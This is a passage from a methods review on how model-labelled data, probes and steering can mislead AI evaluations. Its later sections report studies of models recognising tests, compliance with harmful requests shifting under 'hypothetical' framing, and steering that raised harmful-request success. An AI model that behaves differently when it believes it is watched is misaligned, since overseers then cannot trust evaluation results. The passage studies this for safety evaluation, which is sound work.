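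All of these hypotheses concern associations. Baumann and colleagues asked, for instance, whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, or whether tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. The researchers did not assign the party or the word, so these comparisons may be confounded. The benchmark is the same regression with human labels, so the error rates measure only the errors introduced by the model's labels, not any confounding. A randomised experiment removes confounding, but the bias from the labels is still δ. The typical size of δ could differ, because an annotator reads the word that defines a keyword group and may react to it, whereas the texts in two randomised groups can be much more alike.

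### Swapping the annotator in published studies

Yang and Wang come closer to the causal question by reanalysing a randomised trial. They first compared models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and found that those with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. This much disagreement is unsurprising, since two models that are each right 70% of the time and err independently would disagree on at least 42%. Disagreement matters for an estimated effect only if it is uneven across the groups being compared.

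The trial tested a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. The estimated effect on argumentative writing in social studies was 0.44 when human raters scored the pupils' essays. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays and repeated the analysis. The estimated effect was positive and significant with every model's scores, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

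GPT-oss-120B agreed best with the human scores, with a correlation of 0.73, but the effect estimated from its labels was in the right direction and much too small. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original estimate, with a correlation of 0.65. If the effects are in standard deviations and each model's score is the human score plus unrelated noise, the estimate should shrink in proportion to the correlation, to 0.32 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B in fact gave the larger estimate, which suggests that the models' errors differed between pupils who had the programme and pupils who did not.

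Their second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. This is an association between a report's tone and its content. The original estimate, from crowd workers' labels, was 0.24. Labels from two of the eight models gave estimates with the opposite sign, and one of those models was Gemma-3-27B, the best model for the reading trial. So how well an annotator recovers one estimand is weak evidence of how well it will recover another.

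### When the label defines the treatment

In the studies discussed so far, the annotator labels the outcome. It can also label the treatment. For example, an evaluator might have a model flag the transcripts in which an agent suspects it is being tested, then compare behaviour in flagged and unflagged transcripts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examined this case with 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A small language model labelled which jobs were remote, and the question was how much more those jobs paid after adjusting for other characteristics.

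The labels were good by the usual checks. They disagreed with the employers' own entries on only about 8% of postings, and the false-positive rate was below 1% in every group of similar jobs. But the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was 0.086 in log salary, compared with 0.14 after correction. The model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. Remote status was easier to miss in a long posting than at the top of a short one, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs.

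Farahat separated the effect of the number of misses from the effect of which postings were missed. When the same number of misses was assigned at random, the bias fell by two thirds. Correcting all the misses removed the bias, while correcting the false positives did not change it. Checking a sample of flagged postings, the most common validation, would therefore not have revealed the source of the bias. More data would not have helped either. In 200 resamples of the full size, the naive 95% confidence interval never contained the corrected value.

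### Are the human labels right?

Every comparison above treats human labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 language models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated on the same texts. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Some apparent annotator error may therefore be ambiguity that no labeller could resolve.

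This seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues, who found no relation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But they had removed the texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so their data could hardly show the effect of ambiguity. Their models were also older, with GPT-4o among the strongest, while Nakamura and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement, not the effects estimated from the labels. Two labellers who agree equally well with a third can still label the ambiguous texts differently, and if one condition produces more of those texts, the estimated effect will depend on who did the labelling.

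### Keeping the probabilities

A language-model annotator can give a probability for each label instead of only the most likely label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether using these probabilities improves regression estimates. They estimated associations, such as the difference in hate speech between platforms, using three models and three collections of texts: news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. When the model's output replaced the human label, the probabilities gave a smaller error than single labels in only five of nine comparisons. When Wang and Li also corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels, by prediction-powered inference or a related method, the probabilities gave a smaller error in all nine.

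In their hate speech results, correction also changes which annotator is best. The first column is the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of human votes. The other columns give the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points. The corrections use 300 human-labelled comments.

| Annotator | Distance from human votes | Error, uncorrected | Error, simple correction | Error, learned correction |
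|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 4.62 | 5.78 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 3.84 | 5.62 | 4.78 |

Without correction, the closer a model's labels were to the human votes, the larger the error in its estimates. With either correction, Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest error, just as the more accurate of the two judges did once human labels had removed the bias. Three models are too few to establish a rule, though, and Qwen3-32B's uncorrected estimates were better than any corrected ones. Its errors happened to be similar across platforms, which an analyst could not have known without human labels. The human labels alone gave an error of 5.23. Adding a model's labels with the simple correction increased that error for two of the three annotators, while the learned correction, which also fits a small model to the human labels, reduced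 it for all three.

In a simulation, Wang and Li held the annotator's agreement with the most likely category at 80% and changed only the pattern of its errors. With uncorrected probabilities, the coefficient error was 0.7 percentage points when the annotator's errors were random and 7.4 points when they depended on a variable in the regression. When the errors were random but agreement was only 60%, the coefficient error was 2.3 points.

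### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers also use language models in place of the people in an experiment. They describe a person to the model, present one of the experimental conditions, and ask how that person would respond. The model's prediction replaces the outcome, and the same formula applies, with ε as the error in predicting the person's response.

Hullman and colleagues describe when the estimated average effect is still right. Suppose the model overstates one person's donations by $5 and understates another's by $3, whatever the condition. If the same simulated people appear in both conditions, these errors cancel, as Model Q's shared error did. Errors caused by the condition's description do not cancel this way, so their average has to be the same in both conditions. If the individual errors also grow or shrink with the condition, those changes have to average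 zero.

Hullman and colleagues collect mixed evidence on simulating human participants with language models. In simulations of 70 survey experiments, the predicted effects had a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ones, so the models predicted fairly well which treatments work, but they overestimated the size of the effects. In a separate set of 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulated effect is therefore weak evidence of a real one. Simulated participants look better suited to choosing which of several treatments to test on people, though small effects are a problem there too. In one set of simulations, the predicted sign was right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two with the wrong sign were among the smaller effects.

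Correcting the simulations with human data removes the bias but has so far added little precision. When researchers added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones, their estimates were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions.

### Labelled transcripts in safety experiments

Safety evaluators often have a language model label transcripts for deception or harm and then compare the rates between conditions. Even with random assignment, the difference in labelled rates is off by δ. As with judges, estimating δ takes human labels on a random sample from each condition. If 8% of the model's labels are wrong, a δ of 0.10 would reach two standard errors with about 64 human-labelled transcripts per condition, and a δ of 0.05 with about 256. The sample has to include transcripts that the model did not flag, because misses occur only among those, and misses caused all of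 Farahat's bias. The human labellers should not know which condition a transcript came from.

Farahat's finding about long postings matters especially for evaluations of agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of steps. Suppose an annotator catches 90% of harmful acts in short transcripts and 60% in long ones, and raises no false alarms. All the transcripts are short until a mitigation makes half of them long, but the true harm rate stays at 20%. The labelled rate falls from 18% to 15%, so the mitigation appears to reduce harm.

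Relabelling the transcripts with several annotators is a cheap further check. If the sign of the effect changes, as it did with the Russian news, the conclusion depends on the choice of annotator. Agreement is weaker evidence, because annotators can all err in the same direction. In the reading trial, the labels from all eight models gave estimates below the human one. Evaluators should also commit to an annotator and prompt before they see any effects. Baumann and colleagues found a combination of model and prompt that produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

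The 31% risk of a wrong conclusion is not a good estimate for safety work, because it comes from older models, short texts and many small differences near the significance threshold, and current annotators make fewer errors. Running the same prompts under both conditions also prevents differences in the prompts from causing differential error, but differences in the answers can still cause it.

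## Probes: detecting a concept and changing behaviour

A probe takes as input an AI system's activations, the numbers the system computes while processing a text, whereas judges and annotators read what the system writes. Researchers train probes to detect, for example, whether a model represents a statement as false or represents that someone is testing it. They often reuse the same probe to change the model's behaviour, which assumes that a direction in the activations that detects a concept well will also control it.

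### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state h, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. To fit a linear probe, researchers collect texts with and without a concept and record h at one layer, usually at the last token. They then look, often by logistic regression, for a direction w whose score w·h tends to be higher for texts with the concept. The probe's AUROC on held-out texts measures how well this score separates the two groups.

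Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the same hidden state, changing h to h + aw, and then runs the rest of the model. The researcher runs each prompt with and without this addition, so the average difference between the outputs is its causal effect, free of confounding.

AUROC can't estimate how activations affect the model's output because nobody has intervened on the activations. It measures how activations differ between two sets of texts. Even if the texts differed only in the concept, a high AUROC would show only that the concept affects the activations, not that the activations affect the output. A developer who only wants to detect the concept doesn't need to know the effect on output, and can reasonably use AUROC to choose a probe.

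### Why the best detector can steer badly

Let Δ be the mean hidden state of texts with the concept minus the mean of those without it. Let Σ be the covariance within each class, which records how much the entries of h vary, and vary together, among texts of the same class. Along a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

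d = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw).

If the hidden states are normally distributed with the same Σ in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The direction with the largest d then also has the highest AUROC. Setting the derivative of d to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to Δ, so the best direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. It gives the most weight to features that vary little within a class, because even a small shift in such a feature reliably signals the concept.

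The mean difference Δ ignores this variation, but it is useful for steering. If the behaviour depends on the hidden state h through g·h, for some vector g, then adding Δ changes the behaviour by g·Δ, which is the average difference in behaviour between the two classes of text. Adding the best probe changes it by g·Σ⁻¹Δ, which has no such interpretation because Σ describes how the texts vary, not how the model uses its hidden state.

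Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 1 and 0.01 and a mean difference of (1, 1). The best probe is proportional to (1/1, 1/0.01), or (1, 100), although only the first coordinate drives the behaviour.

| Direction | Unit vector | AUROC | Change in first coordinate per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | (0.01, 1.00) | almost 1 | 0.01 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | almost 1 | 0 |
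| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

The best steering direction is the worst detector of the four, and Kendall's tau between AUROC and the effect is −0.67. But if the second coordinate drove the behaviour instead, the best probe would change it by almost 1 per unit step and the mean difference by only 0.71. Labelled activations can't distinguish these two cases, however many texts the researcher collects, because every AUROC in the table would be the same in both.

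When the coordinates are correlated, adding the best probe can move a coordinate in the wrong direction. Suppose both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.9 and the mean difference is (0.5, 1). The best probe points along (−0.4, 0.55), because subtracting the first coordinate cancels noise in the second. Adding this probe lowers the first coordinate, although that coordinate is higher on average in texts with the concept.

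### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this split in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts fully for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class. In the two-coordinate example τ is 0.505, and the direction at λ = τ has an AUROC of 0.996 and moves the first coordinate by 0.32 per unit step.

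A strong push changes much of what a model does, so a direction could look effective only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all directions at the same small amount of change. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much higher the model scored a true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after a review.

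| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| λ that detects best | 0.3τ–3τ | τ–3τ |
| λ that steers best | 32τ–316τ | 10τ–32τ |
| Best probe's effect, relative to the mean difference | 0.21–0.64 | 0.99–1.11 |

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best was. The mean difference itself had an AUROC of only 0.60–0.89. An evaluator who chose a truthfulness direction by AUROC would lose between a third and four fifths of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, they would lose none of that effect, although an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly.

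The sentiment result seems to depend on using different texts for probing and steering. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the steering prompt, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in two of the three models.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect. The 60 combinations share three models and two concepts, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent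 tests.

The size of the effects fits the explanation from the two-coordinate example. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each steering curve by assuming that only a push's component along the mean difference changes behaviour. Their predictions correlated at 0.91 or higher with the measured effects in all six combinations, but were too low for Gemma.

The gap was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards it so that the models would decline questions they could not answer. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the best probe raised the rate of declining by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The increases were 28 and 30 points in Qwen, and 18 points for both methods in Gemma.

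Other comparisons also show that a high AUROC doesn't predict how much a probe will change behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B to use fewer tools, using directions that separate code headings from reasoning headings. A probe with an AUROC of 1.000 lowered average tool use to 1.235, while the mean difference lowered it to 0.235. A probe trained on shuffled labels left it at 1.755, so the real probe did have some effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two kinds of direction classified a model's failures on medical questions with almost equal accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%) but pointed clearly different ways, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

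Researchers also use probe accuracy to decide which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested this in speech recognition models. For speaker age in HuBERT, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.64, and the best layer for detection was adjacent to the best layer for steering. For speaker gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and detection worked best at layer 9 but steering at layer 23. Probe accuracy can therefore narrow the search for a layer in some models, but researchers need a steering test to identify those models.

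### Perfect detection with the wrong effect

The mean difference can also fail to change behaviour as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The mean difference in activations between the two sets of questions separated them with an AUC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

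This seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker, who found that the mean difference steers well and detects less well. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies defined their classes differently. Sadeghi and Becker labelled texts as true or false and measured whether the model came to prefer true answers, so the label matched the behaviour. Their "unknown" labels came from the model's own answers, and the model already declined most of the questions in that class. Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether the thing they asked about existed, but measured refusal. Their model usually answered questions about invented things, so the mean difference contained little of what makes it refuse. It was nearly at right angles to the direction they used to produce refusals, with a cosine of −0.06.

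The detection task was also easy, because many of the invented names look invented and a direction could separate the questions partly by their wording. Galeone and colleagues argue that wording is not the whole explanation, because the model's activations also separated obscure real things from well-known ones. But a direction may carry information about both wording and familiarity, and only one of them may affect refusal.

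They built their refusal direction from the model's output weights by contrasting words that open a refusal with words that open an answer. This direction detected invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7. They then rotated another detection direction, also built from output weights, by 15 degrees towards refusal. On 30 harder questions about invented facts, the rotated direction raised refusals from 13% to 60%, with one wrongful refusal among 55 real questions. This test did not include the unrotated direction. In an earlier test on 20 easier questions, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The rotation itself may therefore have contributed little.

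For output format, one direction worked for both detection and control. It separated answers in plain JSON (a data format) from answers wrapped in code markers, and adding it removed the markers every time. Galeone and colleagues also tested whether the angle between a detection direction and a control direction predicts whether steering will work, and concluded that it does not. When they built the detection direction separately from activations, the angle was close to 90 degrees for format as well, although format was easy to control.

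### Probe directions that do steer

Several studies found that probe directions have specific effects on behaviour. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers, then added the probe's direction during generation. In Qwen2-7B, where the probe had an AUC of 0.94, the error rate on 617 held-out questions was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points and directions at right angles to the probe changed it by 0.3, both with the opposite sign to the probe's effect. Across six models, the probe's effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

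These results are compatible with those of Sadeghi and Becker, because a direction can have a real effect and still be far from the best available. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with random directions, not with the mean difference. The 9.1 points are also the gap between steering towards "correct" and steering the opposite way. Compared with no steering, steering towards "correct" lowered the error rate only from 56% to 52%.

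*Don't Ask* (2026) covers more concepts. A separate model read pairs of responses steered in opposite directions along a probe and judged which was closer to the intended state. Across 32 combinations of model and concept, it chose correctly in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of the 32 combinations.

The strongest effects come from *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), which studied the language a model writes in. For each layer, Srivastav split the activations into 150 components and kept the one that best separated two languages, which is selection by a detection score. Adding the selected direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. The separation score was not enough to choose the layer, because the effective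 layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. Strong steering in late layers often produced repetitive text.

These successes with language and output format may have occurred because the labels describe the output itself, so a feature that identifies the label is likely to be close to whatever produces the words. When a label describes the prompt, such as whether a named country exists, it can be easy to predict from features that have no influence on the response. But even when the label describes the output, the best detector may not be the best steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes had such a label and still steered weakly.

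### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, but its label describes the prompt. In the earlier example from Heidari and colleagues, probes distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with AUROCs above 0.7, but their scores had correlations below 0.19 with whether the model remarked on being tested. Two features of the experiment make this contrast look larger than it is.

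The AUROC measured how well the probe separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user conversations. The correlation used only the MASK prompts, all of which were tests. The probe's scores might separate tests from ordinary conversations very well but vary little among tests, or vary for irrelevant reasons. Pooled and within-task AUC can differ in the same way.

Remarks about testing were also rare. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none, and this limits the correlation. If a share p of the answers contain a remark, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the presence of a remark is

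√12 × √(p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5),

where the AUC is for predicting remarks. With remarks in 6.1% of answers, as in Olmo3-32B, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.41. In Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% of answers had one, the limit is 0.07.

There is little evidence that the probes predicted remarks. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was no better than that of random directions. The highest correlation in absolute value was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, but this is the best value among many layers, and random directions reached 0.134 in the same model. A correlation below 0.19 doesn't rule out a useful relation, though. If every answer is counted separately and all remarks are treated alike, 0.134 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, and 0.188 to about 0.74 (or 0.26 if the relation was reversed). An AUC of 0.74 would be about as good as some of the probes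 were at detecting tests.

Steering gave a clearer result in some models. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the six models. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average score for remarks, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. Pushing the other way had smaller effects, but there were so few remarks without steering that the score could hardly fall.

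### Test-like wording and safety behaviour

A model can say that it is being tested without behaving differently, so safety evaluators need to measure its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing the wording around a request while keeping the request the same. In one model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, presenting 2,587 tasks as hypothetical instead of real lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

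They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in their original form and with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 comparisons of a model's compliance with and without a framing, 21 showed a significant difference. The largest increase in compliance was 30 percentage points, in Qwen2-7B, when the request described a hypothetical situation. The table gives the average over all the models.

| Framing | Average compliance |
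|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Telling a model that a situation is real and telling it that someone is grading the answer both made it more cautious. If the model behaved well only because it believed it was being tested, the two framings should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any reminder that the answer has consequences makes models more careful. The framing experiment therefore estimates the effect of particular words, and belief in a test is only one possible explanation for that effect. The estimates also depend on how the answers are classified. When Nayan and colleagues used keywords instead of a language model, only one of the 140 comparisons was significant.

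In Llama-3.1-8B, adding an "evaluation" direction at three layers raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" made the model safer. Random directions had no such effect. Mentioning a grader had lowered compliance on average, so the two ways of increasing apparent evaluation awareness changed safety in opposite directions. Some of the disagreement may arise because the framing results are an average over 35 models and the steering result comes from one. Steering a single layer in three other models had almost no effect on how well they recognised evaluations, so the strength and placement of the intervention also matter.

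Probe scores did not reflect these differences in behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that ask a model whether its developers are overseeing it, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the AUROC of a probe trained on the original wording stayed at 0.98 or higher. Across models, how well a probe could detect evaluations also had almost no correlation with how well the model itself identified them (−0.11).

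Another predictive score did correlate with a framing effect. Nayan and colleagues found that models that were better at classifying transcripts as evaluation or deployment changed their behaviour less when the framing of a harmful request changed. The correlation was −0.79, and almost as strong after adjusting for model size. It was the only significant correlation of the 15 they tested, but its p-value was below 0.001, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation does not show that better recognition makes a model more stable, since the same training could cause both.

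A probe trained on a single label may also combine beliefs with different effects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. To test whether the remarks caused the difference, they inserted them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Compliance moved in the expected direction for 10 of the 11 remarks they tried. An intervention that halves the number of remarks could therefore raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which kind it removes.

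### Does steering show what the model normally uses?

A steering experiment directly measures what a steering vector does, which is what a developer who plans to deploy the vector needs to know. Researchers often also conclude that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes. A steering effect is weaker evidence for this, because adding the vector can change behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

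Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three directions that make Qwen3-1.7B begin an answer like a refusal. One came from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many separate features) and one from direct optimisation. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the hidden state along any of them, by no more than its own length, made most of the wrong answers open like refusals. Only about a third became full refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had the same result, so the pushes may do little more than trigger a phrase. Directions this different can't all be the one the model normally uses. Kazei also refitted the probe at a slightly earlier point in the computation. The new probe separated the classes equally well, but pushing along its direction had half the effect.

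Large pushes are especially hard to interpret. In the two-coordinate example, the best probe points almost entirely along a coordinate with no influence on behaviour, yet pushing about 71 times as far along it has the same effect as pushing along the mean difference. A random push can also change behaviour when the model is close to undecided. In Sadeghi and Becker's test of "unknown", random directions raised the rate of declining by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. The mean difference had a much larger effect in each model, so most of its effect was specific to its direction, but part might have come simply from disturbing the model.

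A steering experiment that finds no effect is not conclusive either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering along a direction that detected the truth perfectly had no consistent effect at strengths of up to 8.6% of the hidden state's typical size. One of the two models gave no truthful answers at any of these strengths, so a small shift towards truth might not have shown up in its answers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found no effect from steering along a probe's direction. But replacing one item's hidden state with another's, a method called activation patching, changed the model's behaviour, so the layer contained information that the model used and that the probe's direction did not capture.

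Patching inserts a state that the model actually produces, but it changes the whole state, including everything else that differs between the two prompts. Ablation is more selective. It removes only a direction or feature, and tests whether the model's output depends on what was removed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablated features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that the probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features specific to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe was still useful for finding features that affect the output. Removing features chosen by both their place in the probe and their activity changed outputs nearly three times as often as removing those most aligned with the probe.

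Ablation can miss a real cause if the model stores the same information in more than one place. Galeone and colleagues removed a direction that detected invented things from Gemma's hidden state and saw essentially no change in the predicted next word. But they had also found a second, almost perpendicular direction that detected invented things about as well, so removing the first may have left the same information available in the second.

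These limits matter when evaluators steer a model away from "evaluation" to learn how it would behave in deployment. If harmful compliance then rises, the experiment has measured the effect of steering. Evaluators can treat the steered rate as a forecast for deployment only if they also assume that steering recreates the model's deployment state and changes nothing else relevant to safety. They can test part of this assumption by steering in random directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text. If the developer has logs of real use, a more direct test would be to compare the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's answers to similar real requests.

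## Accuracy on fixed tests and the effect of putting a model to use

Putting a model to use is an intervention, just as steering inside a model is. Evaluators usually choose a model by its score on data collected before it is used, but the effect of using it depends on how doctors respond to its alerts, what another model learns from its rewards, or how well a novice works with its help.

### The most accurate alerts and the best survival

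In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) simulate a hospital with four equally common types of patient. An alerting model takes a patient's type as input and either warns clinicians of an oncoming disease or gives no alert. The patients most likely to develop the disease gain least from an alert, because clinicians may already be watching them.

| Patient type | Chance of disease | Survival without an alert | Gain in survival from an alert |
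|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each alert also adds 0.1 times the model's accuracy to survival, because clinicians trust a reliable model more. Model R alerts for the two riskiest types, 0 and 1, and Model S alerts for types 1, 2 and 3. The figures below are calculated from the table.

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
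| Accuracy at predicting the disease | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Brier score | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Survival | 48% | 71% |

Model S predicts disease worse than a coin toss. Using it still saves far more patients, because it alerts clinicians to every type of patient that benefits substantially.

The simulation shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. The reversal depends on which models are available. A model that alerted for every patient would beat both, with an accuracy of 67.5% and survival of 77%, because lost trust is the only downside of an alert in the simulation. In a real hospital, constant alerts would also take up clinicians' attention. Real trials of accurate models have had mixed results. Chen and Oberst cite a failed trial of AI-assisted heart diagnosis and more successful trials of AI-based antibiotic recommendations.

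### What an old trial shows about a new model

Hospitals update their models too often to run a trial of every version. Chen and Oberst therefore work out what an earlier randomised trial implies about a model that was not in it. They make three assumptions:

- For the same patient and the same alert, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome.
- When a model is silent, clinicians act as they would without any model.
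- The outcome has known limits. For survival these are 0 and 1.

The simulated trial had three arms: no alerts, a model that alerted only for type 1, and a model that alerted for types 2 and 3. Both models were less accurate than Model S. Model S gives no alert for type 0, so its survival rate for that type equals the 30% of untreated patients in the trial. For types 1, 2 and 3, Model S gives the same alerts as a less accurate trial model, so the survival rates recorded in the trial (94%, 84% and 74%) are lower limits. No model more accurate than Model S gave these alerts in the trial, so the upper limit is 100%. Averaging over the four types puts survival with Model S between 70% and 83%.

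Model R alerts for type 0, which neither trial model did, so survival for that type could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Overall survival under Model R is between 36% and 63%. With enough data, the trial therefore shows that Model S is better than Model R, although it tested neither. If the trial had compared only the type 1 model against no alerts, the range for Model S would have been 31% to 83%, which overlaps with Model R's. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials with several models that differ in their outputs and accuracy.

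Such a trial can also show that an assumption is false. The first assumption is wrong if patients for whom two models give the same output do worse under the more accurate model. The second is wrong if survival differs between models among patients for whom neither model raises an alert, which could happen if clinicians come to take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

The method suits alerts because there are only two possible outputs. Two chatbots rarely give the same answer word for word, so an evaluator would first have to group answers that plausibly have the same effect.

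### Treatment that hides the predicted risk

A model can also score badly because people acted to prevent what it predicts. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are high-risk, with a 60% chance of a heart attack if untreated, and half are low-risk, with a 20% chance. Doctors give three quarters of the high-risk patients a drug that lowers their risk to 20%, and treat no one else. The recorded heart attack rate among high-risk patients is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30.

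Model U predicts the untreated risks, 0.6 and 0.2. Model V predicts the recorded rates, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, recorded outcomes | 0.230 | 0.185 |
| Brier score if nobody were treated | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| AUC, recorded outcomes | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| AUC if nobody were treated | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A doctor deciding whom to treat needs Model U, but Model V has the better ordinary Brier score. Both models have the same AUC because they rank patients identically, and treatment has made both look like poor predictors.

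Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show how to estimate the second and fourth rows from recorded data. To score a prediction of untreated risk, they weight the squared errors of the untreated patients by inverse propensity. Each untreated high-risk patient in the example counts four times, which gives the correct values of 0.200 and 0.245. For AUC, they weight each pair of patients by the product of the two patients' weights. Without weights, the AUC among untreated patients would be 0.66 instead of 0.71, because high-risk patients make up only a fifth of that group.

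The weighted score is valid even when the prediction model is wrong, but it requires overlap, a correct model of who gets treated, and evaluation data that record every confounder. The prediction model doesn't need the confounders as inputs, so a hospital can evaluate a simple tool using much more detailed records. Boyer and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, which adds a model of the prediction error.

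In one simulation, ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 2.9 on recorded outcomes, and a regression weighted to predict untreated outcomes had an error of 5.5. When treatment was withheld from everyone, their errors were 3.6 and 1.0 respectively. Choosing by the ordinary score therefore meant picking the model with more than three times the error in the untreated population. The weighted score recovered both models' errors without treatment.

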